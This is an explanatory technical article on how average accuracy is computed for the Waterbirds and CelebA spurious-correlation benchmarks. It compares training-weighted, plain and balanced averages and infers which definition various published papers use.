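# How average accuracy is defined on Waterbirds and CelebA, and why it matters

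## What are Waterbirds and CelebA, and how do their test sets differ from their training sets?

Waterbirds and CelebA are labelled image datasets that machine learning researchers use to check whether a classifier has learned to recognise the right thing or only something that tends to appear beside it. In Waterbirds, the classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the misleading cue is the background. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, it must tell whether a person has blond hair, and the misleading cue is gender. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues created Waterbirds and set up the hair-colour task on the existing CelebA dataset in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Both are still in use, Waterbirds in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) and CelebA in *HSFM* (2026).

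Papers that use these datasets usually report both average accuracy and accuracy on the group of images that the classifier gets wrong most often. The average depends on the mix of images it is taken over. The Waterbirds test set has a very different mix from its training set, while CelebA's training and test sets have nearly the same mix.

### Spurious correlations and groups

A spurious correlation is a link between the label and some other attribute of the image that holds in the training data but may fail elsewhere. Under the formal definition in *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), knowing the label makes the attribute much more probable in the training data than the object's own features would, but the label makes no such difference in the test data.

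Each dataset has two labels and two attribute values, which give four groups, such as waterbirds on land or blond men. Group accuracy is the share of a group's test images that the classifier gets right, and worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the four. A minority group is rare in training because its images break the usual link between label and attribute. In Waterbirds, the minority groups are waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. *Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) lists both blond men and non-blond women as minority groups in CelebA, since both break the link. But non-blond women are the largest group in the training set, and only blond men are rare.

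Worst-group accuracy shows failures that overall accuracy can hide. A Waterbirds classifier that ignored the bird and answered from the background alone would be right 95% of the time on images with the same mix of groups as the training set, but its worst-group accuracy would be zero. The gap can be even larger on CelebA, where a classifier that judged women's hair perfectly and called every man non-blond would get 99.1% of the official test images right but misclassify every blond man.

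### ERM and group DRO

Empirical risk minimization (ERM), one of two training methods that recur in this literature, is ordinary training. It adjusts the network to minimize the average loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions are, over the whole training set. Every image counts equally, so the 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set carry 1.2% of the weight, and a network can do poorly on them with little effect on the average loss.

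Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) computes the average loss separately for each group and minimizes the largest of these averages. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues gives each group a weight that rises when the group's loss is high, so training keeps shifting toward the groups on which the model does badly. The method needs a group label for every training image, but the trained model is not given group labels at test time.

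Group DRO also needs a way to keep the network from memorizing its training set, because a large network can fit every training image, leaving no loss to reduce in any group. With standard settings, Sagawa and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% on CelebA for both ERM and group DRO. After they searched over stronger penalties on the network's parameters and earlier stopping points, group DRO reached 88.9% and ERM 47.8%. After the same search on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 91.4% and ERM 63.7%.

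### How Sagawa and colleagues built Waterbirds

The birds come from CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), a set of photographs of 200 species. Each photograph has a species name and a mask marking the bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues labelled seabirds (albatrosses, gulls, terns and others) and waterfowl (mallards, grebes and others) as waterbirds, and everything else as landbirds. They cut each bird out along its mask and pasted it onto a photograph from Places, a collection of scenes. The water backgrounds show ocean or natural lakes, and the land backgrounds show bamboo or broadleaf forest.

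Waterbirds keeps CUB's official division into training and test photographs, with a random fifth of the training photographs set aside for choosing settings and deciding when to stop training (validation). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds appear on land. In the validation and test sets, half of the landbirds and half of the waterbirds appear on land, and the rest appear on water.

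Chakraborty, Sletten and Kampffmeyer (2024), in *ExMap*, give the counts for both datasets. The percentages are each group's share of its split.

| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 467 | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Landbirds on water | 184 (3.8%) | 466 | 2,255 (38.9%) |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) | 133 | 642 (11.1%) |
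| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 133 | 642 (11.1%) |
| All | 4,795 | 1,199 | 5,794 |
| **CelebA** | | | |
| Non-blond women | 71,629 (44.0%) | 8,535 | 9,767 (48.9%) |
| Non-blond men | 66,874 (41.1%) | 8,276 | 7,535 (37.7%) |
| Blond women | 22,880 (14.1%) | 2,874 | 2,480 (12.4%) |
| Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) | 182 | 180 (0.9%) |
| All | 162,770 | 19,867 | 19,962 |

The Waterbirds test set is balanced across backgrounds within each class, but not across classes, though people often simply call it "balanced". Landbirds make up 77% of the training images and 78% of the test images. The validation and test sets have about three and a half landbirds for every waterbird, although *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) describes landbirds as only marginally more numerous in them. The training and test sets differ in how the background relates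 to the bird. In training, 98% of images with a land background show landbirds, and 85% of images with a water background show waterbirds. In the test set, the background carries no information about the bird, so a classifier that looks only at backgrounds falls from 95% accuracy in training to 50% in testing.

The code that generates Waterbirds is public, but copies that other researchers make with it can differ slightly from the original because of random seeds. *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* notes this about its own copy.

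*MaskTune* (2022) also identifies two kinds of error in the dataset. Some Places photographs already had birds in them, so an image labelled "landbird" may also show a waterbird. And some landbirds are labelled as waterbirds because of similarities between species names. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) probably shows the same mistake. It lists the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as water birds, but the Green-tailed Towhee as a land bird. "Eastern" and "Western" both contain the letters "tern", so a text search for terns would have matched all three. CUB has about 29 test photographs per species, so about 87 of the 1,284 test "waterbirds", or 7%, would be landbirds, and classifying them correctly would count as an error.

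After correcting both problems, *MaskTune* reports a worst-group accuracy of 80.8% for ERM, compared with the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues first published with standard settings. The corrections probably explain only part of the increase, because ERM results vary widely between training runs and settings. Chakraborty and colleagues list 76.8% for ERM on a version of Waterbirds with the original image counts.

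### CelebA

*Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild* (2014) introduced CelebA as a dataset for recognising facial attributes in general, not one designed around a misleading cue. A professional labelling company annotated every image with forty attributes. The full set has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, according to *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis* (2018). Sagawa and colleagues used the "blond hair" attribute as the label and the "male" attribute as the misleading cue.

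In CelebA's training set, women appear in 94% of the blond images but also in just over half of the non-blond ones. Gender is therefore a strong predictor of hair colour only for men, of whom 2% are blond, compared with 24% of women. A network that learns this pattern will do badly on blond men and may do well on the other groups.

Sagawa and colleagues used the official split, which assigns the first 8,000 people to training, the next 1,000 to validation and the remaining 1,000 or so to testing. Chakraborty and colleagues guess that the split is random because the proportions are so similar, but the original paper shows that it isn't. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes the group distribution as the same in all three parts, which is close but not exact. Non-blond women rise from 44.0% of the training images to 48.9% of the test images, non-blond men fall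 from 41.1% to 37.7%, and blond men stay at 0.9%.

The correlation between hair color and gender still holds in the CelebA test set, where 20% of women and 2% of men are blond. Under Yang and colleagues' formal definition, the correlation should disappear at test time, which happens in Waterbirds but not in CelebA's official test set.

### Why one test set is balanced and the other is not

Sagawa and colleagues balanced the Waterbirds test set because, with the training proportions, the rare groups would have had too few test images for a reliable accuracy measurement. An accuracy measured on n random images typically misses the true accuracy p by about the binomial standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n).

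ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds is 63.7%. With 642 test images, the standard error is √(0.637 × 0.363/642), or 1.9 percentage points, which matches the figure in the paper. If the 5,794 test images had followed the training proportions, only about 68 would have shown waterbirds on land, and the standard error would have been 5.8 points.

An error of that size would make methods hard to compare. Sagawa and colleagues also tested upweighting, which samples all four groups equally often during training. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.0%, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. If waterbirds on land are the worst group for both methods and the two measurements are independent (a simplification, since both models are tested on the same images), the gap of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 1.7 points in the balanced test set. In the skewed one, the standard error would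 have been about 5.2 points, which is larger than the gap.

The case for balancing the validation set is even stronger. With training proportions, its 1,199 images would have included about 14 waterbirds on land, and at 63.7% accuracy the standard error would have been 13 points. The set actually has 133 such images, which lowers the standard error to about 4 points. Researchers use worst-group accuracy on this set to choose penalties and stopping points, so noise in it leads to poor choices of model. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that balancing makes the setup less realistic, because a practitioner who set aside part of the available data for validation would get a skewed set and find the tuning harder and noisier.

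Balancing the backgrounds means the test set no longer resembles the training data, so Sagawa and colleagues reweight their Waterbirds averages.

They could not do the same for CelebA. A cut-out bird can be pasted onto any background, so the builders of Waterbirds could put any waterbird they had on a land background. CelebA consists of photographs of real people, so pasting cannot produce more blond men. Discarding images from the other groups does even out the proportions, and *HSFM* includes a variant, CelebA\*, with 100 test images from each group. But CelebA\* has only 100 blond men instead of 180, which makes the estimate of accuracy on them less precise. At ERM's accuracy of 47.8%, the standard error rises from 3.7 points to 5.0.

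Sagawa and colleagues kept CelebA's official split, and worst-group accuracy there is usually the accuracy on the same 180 photographs of blond men. Upweighting scored 83.3% on these photographs and group DRO scored 88.9%, a difference of ten images. Sagawa and colleagues could have moved blond men from the training set to the test set. They did something similar with MultiNLI, a text dataset in the same paper, which they reshuffled to leave more examples of rare groups for validation and testing.

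The binomial formula may also understate the uncertainty for CelebA, because it treats the images as independent. The dataset has about twenty photographs per person, so some of the 180 may well show the same man, and a classifier that fails on one of his pictures is likely to fail on others. Label errors also affect the results. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes CelebA's attribute labels as inconsistent and to some degree inaccurate, and each wrong label among the 180 can change the measured accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

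## Which averages are in use, and how is each computed?

Researchers use four averages on Waterbirds and CelebA. They compute each one by multiplying each group's accuracy by a weight and adding up the results.

average = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄

Here a₁ to a₄ are the group accuracies on the test set, and w₁ to w₄ are weights that add up to 1. The four averages differ only in their weights.

### The four formulas

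In this table, N is the number of training images and N_g is the number in group g. The test set has n images, with n_g in group g and n_y in that group's whole class, such as all waterbirds.

| Average | Weight of group g | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Training-weighted | N_g / N | The group's share of the training set |
| Plain test | n_g / n | The group's share of the test set |
| Group-balanced | 1/4 | The same for every group |
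| Class-balanced | 1/2 × n_g / n_y | Half of the group's share of its class in the test set |

The plain test average is the number of correct answers divided by the number of images, so it does not require group labels. It still fits the general formula, because a group with n_g of the n test images and accuracy a_g contributes n_g × a_g correct answers, which gives the group a weight of n_g / n. The script *dfr_evaluate_spurious.py*, which evaluates a method that retrains only the last layer of a network, computes this average by counting correct answers directly. It also saves the four group accuracies, from which readers can compute the other averages.

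The class-balanced average is the mean of the accuracies on the two classes. Every image counts equally within its class, so a large group has more influence than a small one in the same class. The group-balanced average gives every group equal weight, whatever its size. Yang and colleagues define it as the accuracy the model would have on a test set with equal numbers of images from each group. They call it "adjusted accuracy", a name that other papers give to a different average. Their "average accuracy" is the plain test average, and their "balanced accuracy" is the class-balanced one.

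*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also gives a formula for the mean of the group accuracies. As printed, the formula mistakenly counts the images on which the prediction differs from the label, so it gives an error rate. The survey defines a "bias-conflicting accuracy" as well, which averages over the minority groups only. This too is a weighted sum, with weights of zero for the other groups.

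Worst-group accuracy also fits the formula, with a weight of 1 on the group with the lowest accuracy. No choice of weights gives a lower average. Sagawa and colleagues use the corresponding fact about losses to derive group DRO. They first define the goal as finding the model with the lowest loss under the least favourable mix of groups, which always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

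### The weights on each dataset

The weights below follow from the image counts in the previous section, which *SAGE* (2026) and *Mind the GAP* (2024) also list.

| Group | Training-weighted | Plain test | Group-balanced | Class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Waterbirds** | | | | |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 38.9% | 25% | 25% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 38.9% | 25% | 25% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 11.1% | 25% | 25% |
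| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 11.1% | 25% | 25% |
| **CelebA** | | | | |
| Non-blond women | 44.0% | 48.9% | 25% | 28.2% |
| Non-blond men | 41.1% | 37.7% | 25% | 21.8% |
| Blond women | 14.1% | 12.4% | 25% | 46.6% |
| Blond men | 0.9% | 0.9% | 25% | 3.4% |

On Waterbirds, the two minority groups (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) together have 5% of the weight in the training-weighted average and 50% in each of the others. The plain test average differs from the balanced ones in giving the landbird class 78% of the weight instead of 50%.

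*SAGE* and *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describe the Waterbirds test set as roughly balanced across all four groups. If it were, the plain and group-balanced averages would be nearly equal. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) more precisely describes the test set as free of the spurious correlation within each class.

The class-balanced and group-balanced averages are equal on Waterbirds because each class in the test set is split evenly between land and water backgrounds. In the class-balanced average, landbirds on land have a weight of 1/2 × 2,255/4,510, or 25%, and waterbirds on land have a weight of 1/2 × 642/1,284, also 25%.

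The class-balanced and group-balanced averages differ on CelebA because the test set has 2,480 blond women and only 180 blond men. The class-balanced average gives blond men a weight of 1/2 × 180/2,660, or 3.4%, and blond women 46.6%. A model can therefore have a high class-balanced average while failing on blond men. The classifier from the previous section, which judges women's hair perfectly and calls every man non-blond, has a class-balanced average of 96.6% but a group-balanced average of 75%.

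The difference is also large for real models. The ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues has a worst-group accuracy of 47.8% on CelebA. If the worst group is blond men, as it usually is, the model's errors on them lower the plain test average by 0.5 percentage points, the class-balanced average by 1.8 and the group-balanced average by 13.1. A paper that reports only a "balanced" accuracy on CelebA needs to specify whether the average weights classes or groups equally.

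On CelebA, in contrast, the training-weighted and plain test averages are almost the same. The largest difference in weight is 4.9 percentage points, for non-blond women, and the weight of blond men differs by only 0.05 points. The two averages can never be more than 5 points apart, and a gap near that size would take an unrealistic classifier that was right about every non-blond woman and every blond man and wrong about everyone else. If the accuracies on the three large groups are within 10 points of one another, the averages differ by about half a point at most.

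On Waterbirds, the training-weighted average and the plain test average can differ by at most 45 points. The background-only classifier from the previous section reaches this maximum, with averages of 95% and 50% respectively.

### A worked example

Classifier A is a hypothetical Waterbirds model. Its training-weighted average and worst-group accuracy are close to those of the ERM model of Sagawa and colleagues (97.0% and 63.7%). The last three columns show each group's accuracy multiplied by its weight, in percentage points.

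| Group | Accuracy of A (invented) | Training-weighted | Plain test | Group-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5% | 72.59 | 38.72 | 24.88 |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 3.07 | 31.14 | 20.00 |
| Waterbirds on land | 65% | 0.76 | 7.20 | 16.25 |
| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 20.94 | 10.53 | 23.75 |
| **Average** | | **97.4%** | **87.6%** | **84.9%** |

The class-balanced average is also 84.9%. Classifier A gets 89.75% of landbirds and 80% of waterbirds right, and the mean of these is 84.875%.

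The same predictions give averages up to 12.5 points apart. The 9.8-point gap between the training-weighted and plain averages comes almost entirely from how they weight the backgrounds, since the proportion of landbirds is nearly the same in both. The 2.7-point gap between the plain and balanced averages comes entirely from how they weight the classes, since the plain average gives more weight to landbirds, which Classifier A classifies more accurately.

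The averages also differ in which mistakes matter most:

- The training-weighted average is 2.6 points short of 100%. The largest part, 1.1 points, comes from waterbirds on water, although A gets 95% of them right.
- The plain test average is 12.4 points short, of which 7.8 come from landbirds on water.
- The balanced averages are 15.1 points short, of which 8.75 come from waterbirds on land, A's worst group.

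If A's accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 65% to 90% and nothing else changed, the training-weighted average would rise by only 0.3 points, which a reader could easily mistake for noise. The plain average would rise by 2.8 points and the balanced averages by 6.25.

*DRoP* (2024), which studies dataset pruning (training on a selected part of the data), shows the effect of the weights by plotting the average accuracy of the same Waterbirds models in two ways. The main results use the training-weighted average, for comparability with earlier work, and an appendix uses the plain test average, which *DRoP* calls "more standard". The training-weighted average falls rapidly when little of the dataset is left. Most of this fall must come from landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, because these two groups have 95% of the weight.

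### The reweighting rule of Sagawa and colleagues

The training-weighted average comes from Sagawa and colleagues' appendix on their datasets. For Waterbirds, they measure accuracy on each group of test images, then weight these accuracies by "the relative proportion of each group in the (skewed) training dataset".

Sagawa and colleagues reweight the average because they want it to measure in-distribution accuracy, which is how well a model does on new images from the same distribution as its training data. If the test set were chosen at random from that distribution, they could just count correct answers. The Waterbirds test set has a different mix of groups from the training set, and reweighting corrects for this. They can therefore measure accuracy on the rare groups with hundreds of images and still report an in-distribution average.

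*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* follows the same rule but justifies the weighting differently, as a way to reduce uncertainty in the group accuracies, given how few images the minority groups have. The weighting cannot do that, because it is applied after the group accuracies are computed. The extra test images of rare groups reduce the uncertainty, and the weighting keeps those images from distorting the average.

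The published results confirm that Sagawa and colleagues applied the rule. Their ERM model with standard settings has a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. Every group has at least 11.1% of the weight in the plain test average, so this model's plain average is at most 100 − 0.111 × 40, or 95.6%, even if it makes no mistakes on the other groups. The reported average is 97.3%. The gap is larger for an ERM model that they trained for only one pass through the data. Its worst-group accuracy is 6.7%, which limits the plain average to 89.7%, but the reported average is 93.8%.

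The same check works for other papers that report average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without explaining the average. The limit for the two balanced averages is even lower, because each group gets 25% of the weight. If worst-group accuracy is 60%, these averages can be at most 90%. A reported average of 93% would therefore rule out both balanced averages but not the plain one, and an average below 90% would be compatible with all four formulas.

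For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues almost certainly report the plain test average. They give the weighting rule in their paragraph on Waterbirds, as a consequence of balancing the test set, which they could do only for that dataset. Their paragraph on CelebA describes only the official split and the two attributes they used, with no mention of weighting. The instructions they published with their code also give the rule under the Waterbirds heading, with nothing similar under CelebA.

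Their results tables therefore use the single heading "average accuracy" for numbers that they computed in two ways. Both estimate in-distribution accuracy. Using the training-weighted average on CelebA too would make little difference, because it is so close to the plain average there. But someone who takes a plain average on both datasets and compares the results with the published table will get a fair comparison on CelebA and a misleading one on Waterbirds.

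### Reweighting as importance weighting

Restoring the training mix is an example of importance weighting, a standard statistical technique for estimating an average over one population from a sample of another. Each item in the sample counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the target population than in the sampled one. Hsu (2023), in *Balanced error rate*, gives the version for groups:

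importance weight = the group's share of the target population / its share of the sampled population

For the training-weighted average on Waterbirds, the sampled population is the test set and the target has the training set's mix of groups. The weight of a single test image is then:

| Group | Training share / test share | Weight of one image |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% / 38.9% | 1.87 |
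| Landbirds on water | 3.8% / 38.9% | 0.10 |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% / 11.1% | 0.11 |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% / 11.1% | 1.99 |

Each waterbird on water counts as almost two test images, and each landbird on water counts as about a tenth of one. The 642 waterbirds on land together count as 68 images. Adding up the weights of the correctly classified images and dividing by 5,794 gives the same result as weighting the four group accuracies by each group's share of the training set.

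In Hsu's own example, by contrast, one of two groups is rare in the test data but the target population has equal numbers of both, so images from the rare group count for more. The group-balanced average also gives rare groups more weight on CelebA, where one photograph of a blond man counts as much as 54 photographs of non-blond women, and changing one prediction among the blond men moves the average by 0.14 points. Hsu also notes that if the groups are the classes, the weighted error is the "balanced error rate". The class-balanced average is 1 minus this rate.

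Each average is therefore an estimate of accuracy on a different population of images:

- The training-weighted average estimates accuracy on new images with the training set's mix of groups. In Waterbirds, 95% of the birds appear on their usual background.
- The plain test average estimates accuracy on images with the test set's mix. In Waterbirds, landbirds are still more common than waterbirds, but the background carries no information about the bird. In CelebA, the mix is nearly that of the training set.
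- The group-balanced average estimates accuracy where all four groups are equally common. In CelebA, this means that half of all men are blond.
- The class-balanced average estimates accuracy where both classes are equally common but each keeps its own mix from the test set. In CelebA, half of the people are blond, and 93% of the blond people are women.

Training methods have target populations too. Sagawa and colleagues point out that minimizing a weighted loss on the training distribution is equivalent to minimizing the ordinary loss on a distribution where each kind of image is more or less common according to its weight. ERM's target is the training mix, which is also the target of the training-weighted average. Upweighting draws from every group equally often, so its target is the group-balanced mix. In the Waterbirds training set, this means sampling each image of a waterbird on land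 about 62 times as often as each image of a landbird on land. Group DRO has no fixed target mix because its group weights change during training. Comparing these methods by a single average therefore tends to favour the method whose target matches that average.

### When the reweighting is valid

Importance weighting corrects for differences in how common the groups are, but not for changes within them. It assumes that the images and labels in each group have the same distribution in the sampled and target populations. Hsu states this assumption explicitly. Yang and colleagues build it into their definition of the problem, which treats the training and target data as mixtures of the same groups in different proportions.

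Waterbirds satisfies the assumption fairly well, because Sagawa and colleagues used the same kinds of bird photographs and backgrounds in the training and test sets. If they had used forests for training and deserts for testing, the group would still be called "waterbirds on land". But its test accuracy would be a poor estimate of accuracy on new images of waterbirds in forests, and no choice of group weights could correct for this.

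*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* uses Waterbirds to study the opposite shift, from the training mix to the mix in the validation and test sets, which it combines into a target set of 6,993 images. Almost all of this shift is in which backgrounds the birds appear on. The proportions of landbirds and waterbirds hardly change, though the paper attributes part of the shift to them.

The assumption is harder to check for CelebA, because the training and test sets show different people. The training-weighted average relies on each group being about as hard to classify in the test set as in the training set. That seems reasonable for the three large groups, which have thousands of test images each. It is less certain for blond men, who have only 180, but their weight is so small that a 20-point error in their accuracy would change the training-weighted average by less than 0.2 points.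 The same error would change the group-balanced average by 5 points.

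## Which average do published papers report?

On Waterbirds, some published papers report the training-weighted average and others report the plain test average, usually calling either one "average accuracy". The training-weighted average comes from Sagawa and colleagues. Several recent papers take the plain average from SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang and colleagues introduced in *Change is Hard*. Many papers do not define their average, but readers can usually infer it from the accuracy of ordinary training (ERM), which is around 97% with the training-weighted average and often in the 80s with the plain one.

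### What the papers state

Of the works already discussed, *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* and the main results of *DRoP* use Sagawa and colleagues' definition of average accuracy, while Yang and colleagues use the plain average.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) extends group DRO to guard against changes within groups as well as between them. It is unusually clear among recent papers about which average it reports. Its main text defines the average as the mean of the group accuracies, weighted by group size in the training data.

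Four other recent papers give no such definition in their main text:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, use a vision-language model to direct a classifier's attention to the bird.
- Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, penalize a network for relying on differences between backgrounds.
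- Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, retrain a classifier with more weight on images that it gets wrong and is uncertain about.
- Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, build a tree-shaped classifier that sends easy and hard images to different branches.

The table shows which average each work reports for ERM on Waterbirds. Where a work does not define its average, the entry is based on the calculations below.

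| Work | ERM average | Which average it is | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 97.3%, or 97.0% after tuning | Training-weighted | Stated in an appendix |
| *Just Train Twice* (2021) | 97.3% | Training-weighted | Inferred |
| Yang and colleagues (2023) | 84.1% | Plain test | Stated in the paper |
| Jo and colleagues (2025) | 97.3% | Training-weighted | Stated in the main text |
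| Liu and colleagues (2025) | 90.7% | Probably plain test | Inferred |
| Park and colleagues (2025) | 84.1%, from Yang and colleagues | Plain test | Stated in the original source |
| Ye and colleagues (2025) | 97.3% | Training-weighted | Inferred, against the paper's own wording |
| Garg and colleagues (2026) | 97.3%, from earlier work | Training-weighted | Inferred |

It is harder to tell which average papers report for deep feature reweighting (DFR), the last-layer method that *dfr_evaluate_spurious.py* evaluates, because users of the script can report either one. Published averages for DFR on Waterbirds range from 93.6% in Liu and colleagues to 97.0% in Jo and colleagues, who use a version that retrains on training data. These numbers come from different methods and settings, so the range does not show which average each paper reports.

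### Inferring the average from the ERM result

When a paper doesn't define its average accuracy, readers can often work out which average it reports from the published average and worst-group accuracy for ERM, provided both come from the same training runs.

Readers can use the limit from the previous section to check whether a reported average could be the plain average. If the worst-group accuracy is w%, the plain average is at most 100 − 0.111 × (100 − w) percent. An average of 97% or more therefore cannot be plain if the worst-group accuracy is below 73%.

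To test for the training-weighted average, they can work out how many mistakes the model must make on the two common groups, landbirds on land and waterbirds on water. The two minority groups have only 5% of the weight, and neither has an error rate above 100 − w. Together they can lower the average by at most 0.05 × (100 − w) points. The common groups, with 95% of the weight, must account for the rest:

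minimum error rate on the common groups = [(100 − average) − 0.05 × (100 − w)] / 0.95

The background predicts the correct label in these groups, so an ERM model should make few mistakes there. If the formula gives a high error rate for them, the average is probably not training-weighted.

| ERM result | Average | Worst-group accuracy | Highest possible plain average | Minimum error on common groups if training-weighted |
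|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues, standard settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 95.6% | 0.7% |
| Sagawa and colleagues, after tuning | 97.0% | 63.7% | 96.0% | 1.2% |
| Jo and colleagues | 97.3% | 62.6% | 95.9% | 0.9% |
| Yang and colleagues | 84.1% | 69.1% | 96.6% | 15.1% |
| *Just Train Twice*, Ye and colleagues | 97.3% | 72.6% | 97.0% | 1.4% |
| Garg and colleagues | 97.3% | 63.3% | 95.9% | 0.9% |
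| Liu and colleagues | 90.7% | 64.9% | 96.1% | 7.9% |

The method gives the right answer for the papers that state their definition. Sagawa and colleagues and Jo and colleagues report averages that are too high to be plain. The 84.1% that Yang and colleagues report is probably plain. If it were training-weighted, their model would have to misclassify at least 15% of the birds shown on their usual background, which is unlikely for a network that has learned to use the background.

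The 84.1% is also compatible with an ordinary ERM model. For example, a model would have a plain average of 84.1% if it got the following shares right:

- 98.5% of landbirds on land
- 71.2% of landbirds on water
- 69.1% of waterbirds on land
- 94% of waterbirds on water

The same model's training-weighted average would be 96.1%. All but the lowest of these group accuracies are invented, but they show that two papers' ERM averages can differ by 13 points without one model being much worse than the other.

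*Just Train Twice* reports an ERM average of 97.3%. This exceeds the plain limit by only 0.3 points, but the gap is still too large to come from rounding.

CelebA provides a useful comparison, because its training-weighted and plain averages are almost equal. The ERM averages on CelebA in four of the recent papers are close together:

| Paper | Waterbirds average | CelebA average | CelebA worst-group accuracy |
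|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 97.3% | 94.9% | 47.7% |
| Park and colleagues | 84.1% | 95.1% | 62.6% |
| Ye and colleagues | 97.3% | 95.6% | 47.2% |
| Garg and colleagues | 97.3% | 95.7% | 40.3% |

The CelebA averages differ by at most 0.8 points, even though the worst-group accuracies differ by 22 points. On Waterbirds, where the definition of average accuracy matters, the averages differ by 13.2 points.

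The inference works best for ERM, because ERM's group accuracies are far apart. Methods designed for robustness bring the group accuracies closer together, and so the averages are closer together too. For example, Correct-n-Contrast, which trains a network to represent images of the same class similarly, has in three of these papers a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% and an average of 90.9%, which either definition could produce.

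### The ambiguous 90.7%

The ERM average that Liu and colleagues report falls between the usual values. It is below 96.1%, the limit for a plain average, so it could be plain. If it were training-weighted, the model's error rate on the common groups would be at least 7.9%. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ERM model for a single pass through the data, and its training-weighted average of 93.8% means that it misclassified at most 6.5% of the images in those groups. A fully trained model should not do worse than that, so the average from Liu and colleagues is probably plain.

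Liu and colleagues also test their methods on Waterbirds-100%, a version whose training set contains no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water. Training weights would exclude these two groups from the average, so a classifier that used only the background would score 100%. ERM's reported average is 74.8%. If this were training-weighted, the model would have misclassified about a quarter of the birds on their usual background, even though it was trained only on such birds.

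The paper is therefore very unlikely to report the training-weighted average, but it could report the group-balanced one. One table caption refers to "worst and average group accuracy", which could include the mean of the four group accuracies.

The paper's figures for the variance of accuracy across groups are evidence against this reading. For ERM on standard Waterbirds, the variance is 245.9. If the mean of the four group accuracies were 90.7% and the lowest were 64.9%, the other three would add up to 297.9 and average 99.3%. Since none can exceed 100%, ERM would have to classify at least 97.9% of landbirds on water correctly, which is implausible for a model that fails on a third of waterbirds on land. The variance would also be about 222 (dividing by four, the number of groups) or 296 (dividing by three, as in the usual formula for a sample), and neither is close to 245.9.

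The plain average fits much better. If the model correctly classifies 99.5% of landbirds on land, 87.4% of landbirds on water, 64.9% of waterbirds on land and 97% of waterbirds on water, its plain average is 90.7% and the variance of the four group accuracies is 248 (dividing by three). Ordinary ERM behaviour can therefore produce both published numbers if the average is plain. Other combinations would fit as well, so these group accuracies are not necessarily the real ones.

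The same model would have a training-weighted average of 98.1%, so the 90.7% is probably a plain average. The model behind it probably did better than Yang and colleagues' model on landbirds on water, a group with 38.9% of the weight in the plain average. Because that weight is so large, ERM's plain average can vary a good deal between papers. The training-weighted average varies less, because landbirds on water have only 3.8% of its weight.

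### Tables that mix averages

Authors often copy baseline results from earlier papers, so the other rows of a table may not use the same definition of average accuracy as the ERM row.

The results of Garg and colleagues show this most clearly. They credit their ERM result on Waterbirds to an earlier paper, and its average of 97.3% cannot be a plain average. But they also report results for their own model after a brief first round of training, meant only to separate easy images from hard ones. At that stage, the worst-group accuracy is 18.6% and the average is 59.9%. If this average were training-weighted, the model would have misclassified at least 38% of the images in the common groups.

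The reported 59.9% is almost certainly not a training-weighted average, because that would conflict with the paper's explanation of why the method works. Garg and colleagues assume that a briefly trained model mostly follows the background, and in a numerical example for Waterbirds, its predictions match the background 98% of the time. Such a model would have a training-weighted average of about 93% and a plain average of 50%. The reported figure is much closer to the plain average, though it could also be a group-balanced average.

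The main results table therefore appears to compare a training-weighted 97.3% for ERM with a plain or group-balanced 92.8% for the new method. The 4.5-point difference does not measure how much average accuracy the new method loses.

Ye and colleagues may also compare two kinds of average in one table. They use the term "standard average accuracy" and, when explaining how they choose models, describe it as overall accuracy across all validation images, which is the plain average. However, their ERM results match those of *Just Train Twice* on both image datasets, and the Waterbirds average is too high to be plain. Their own method's 95.1% would be a plain average if they computed it as they describe.

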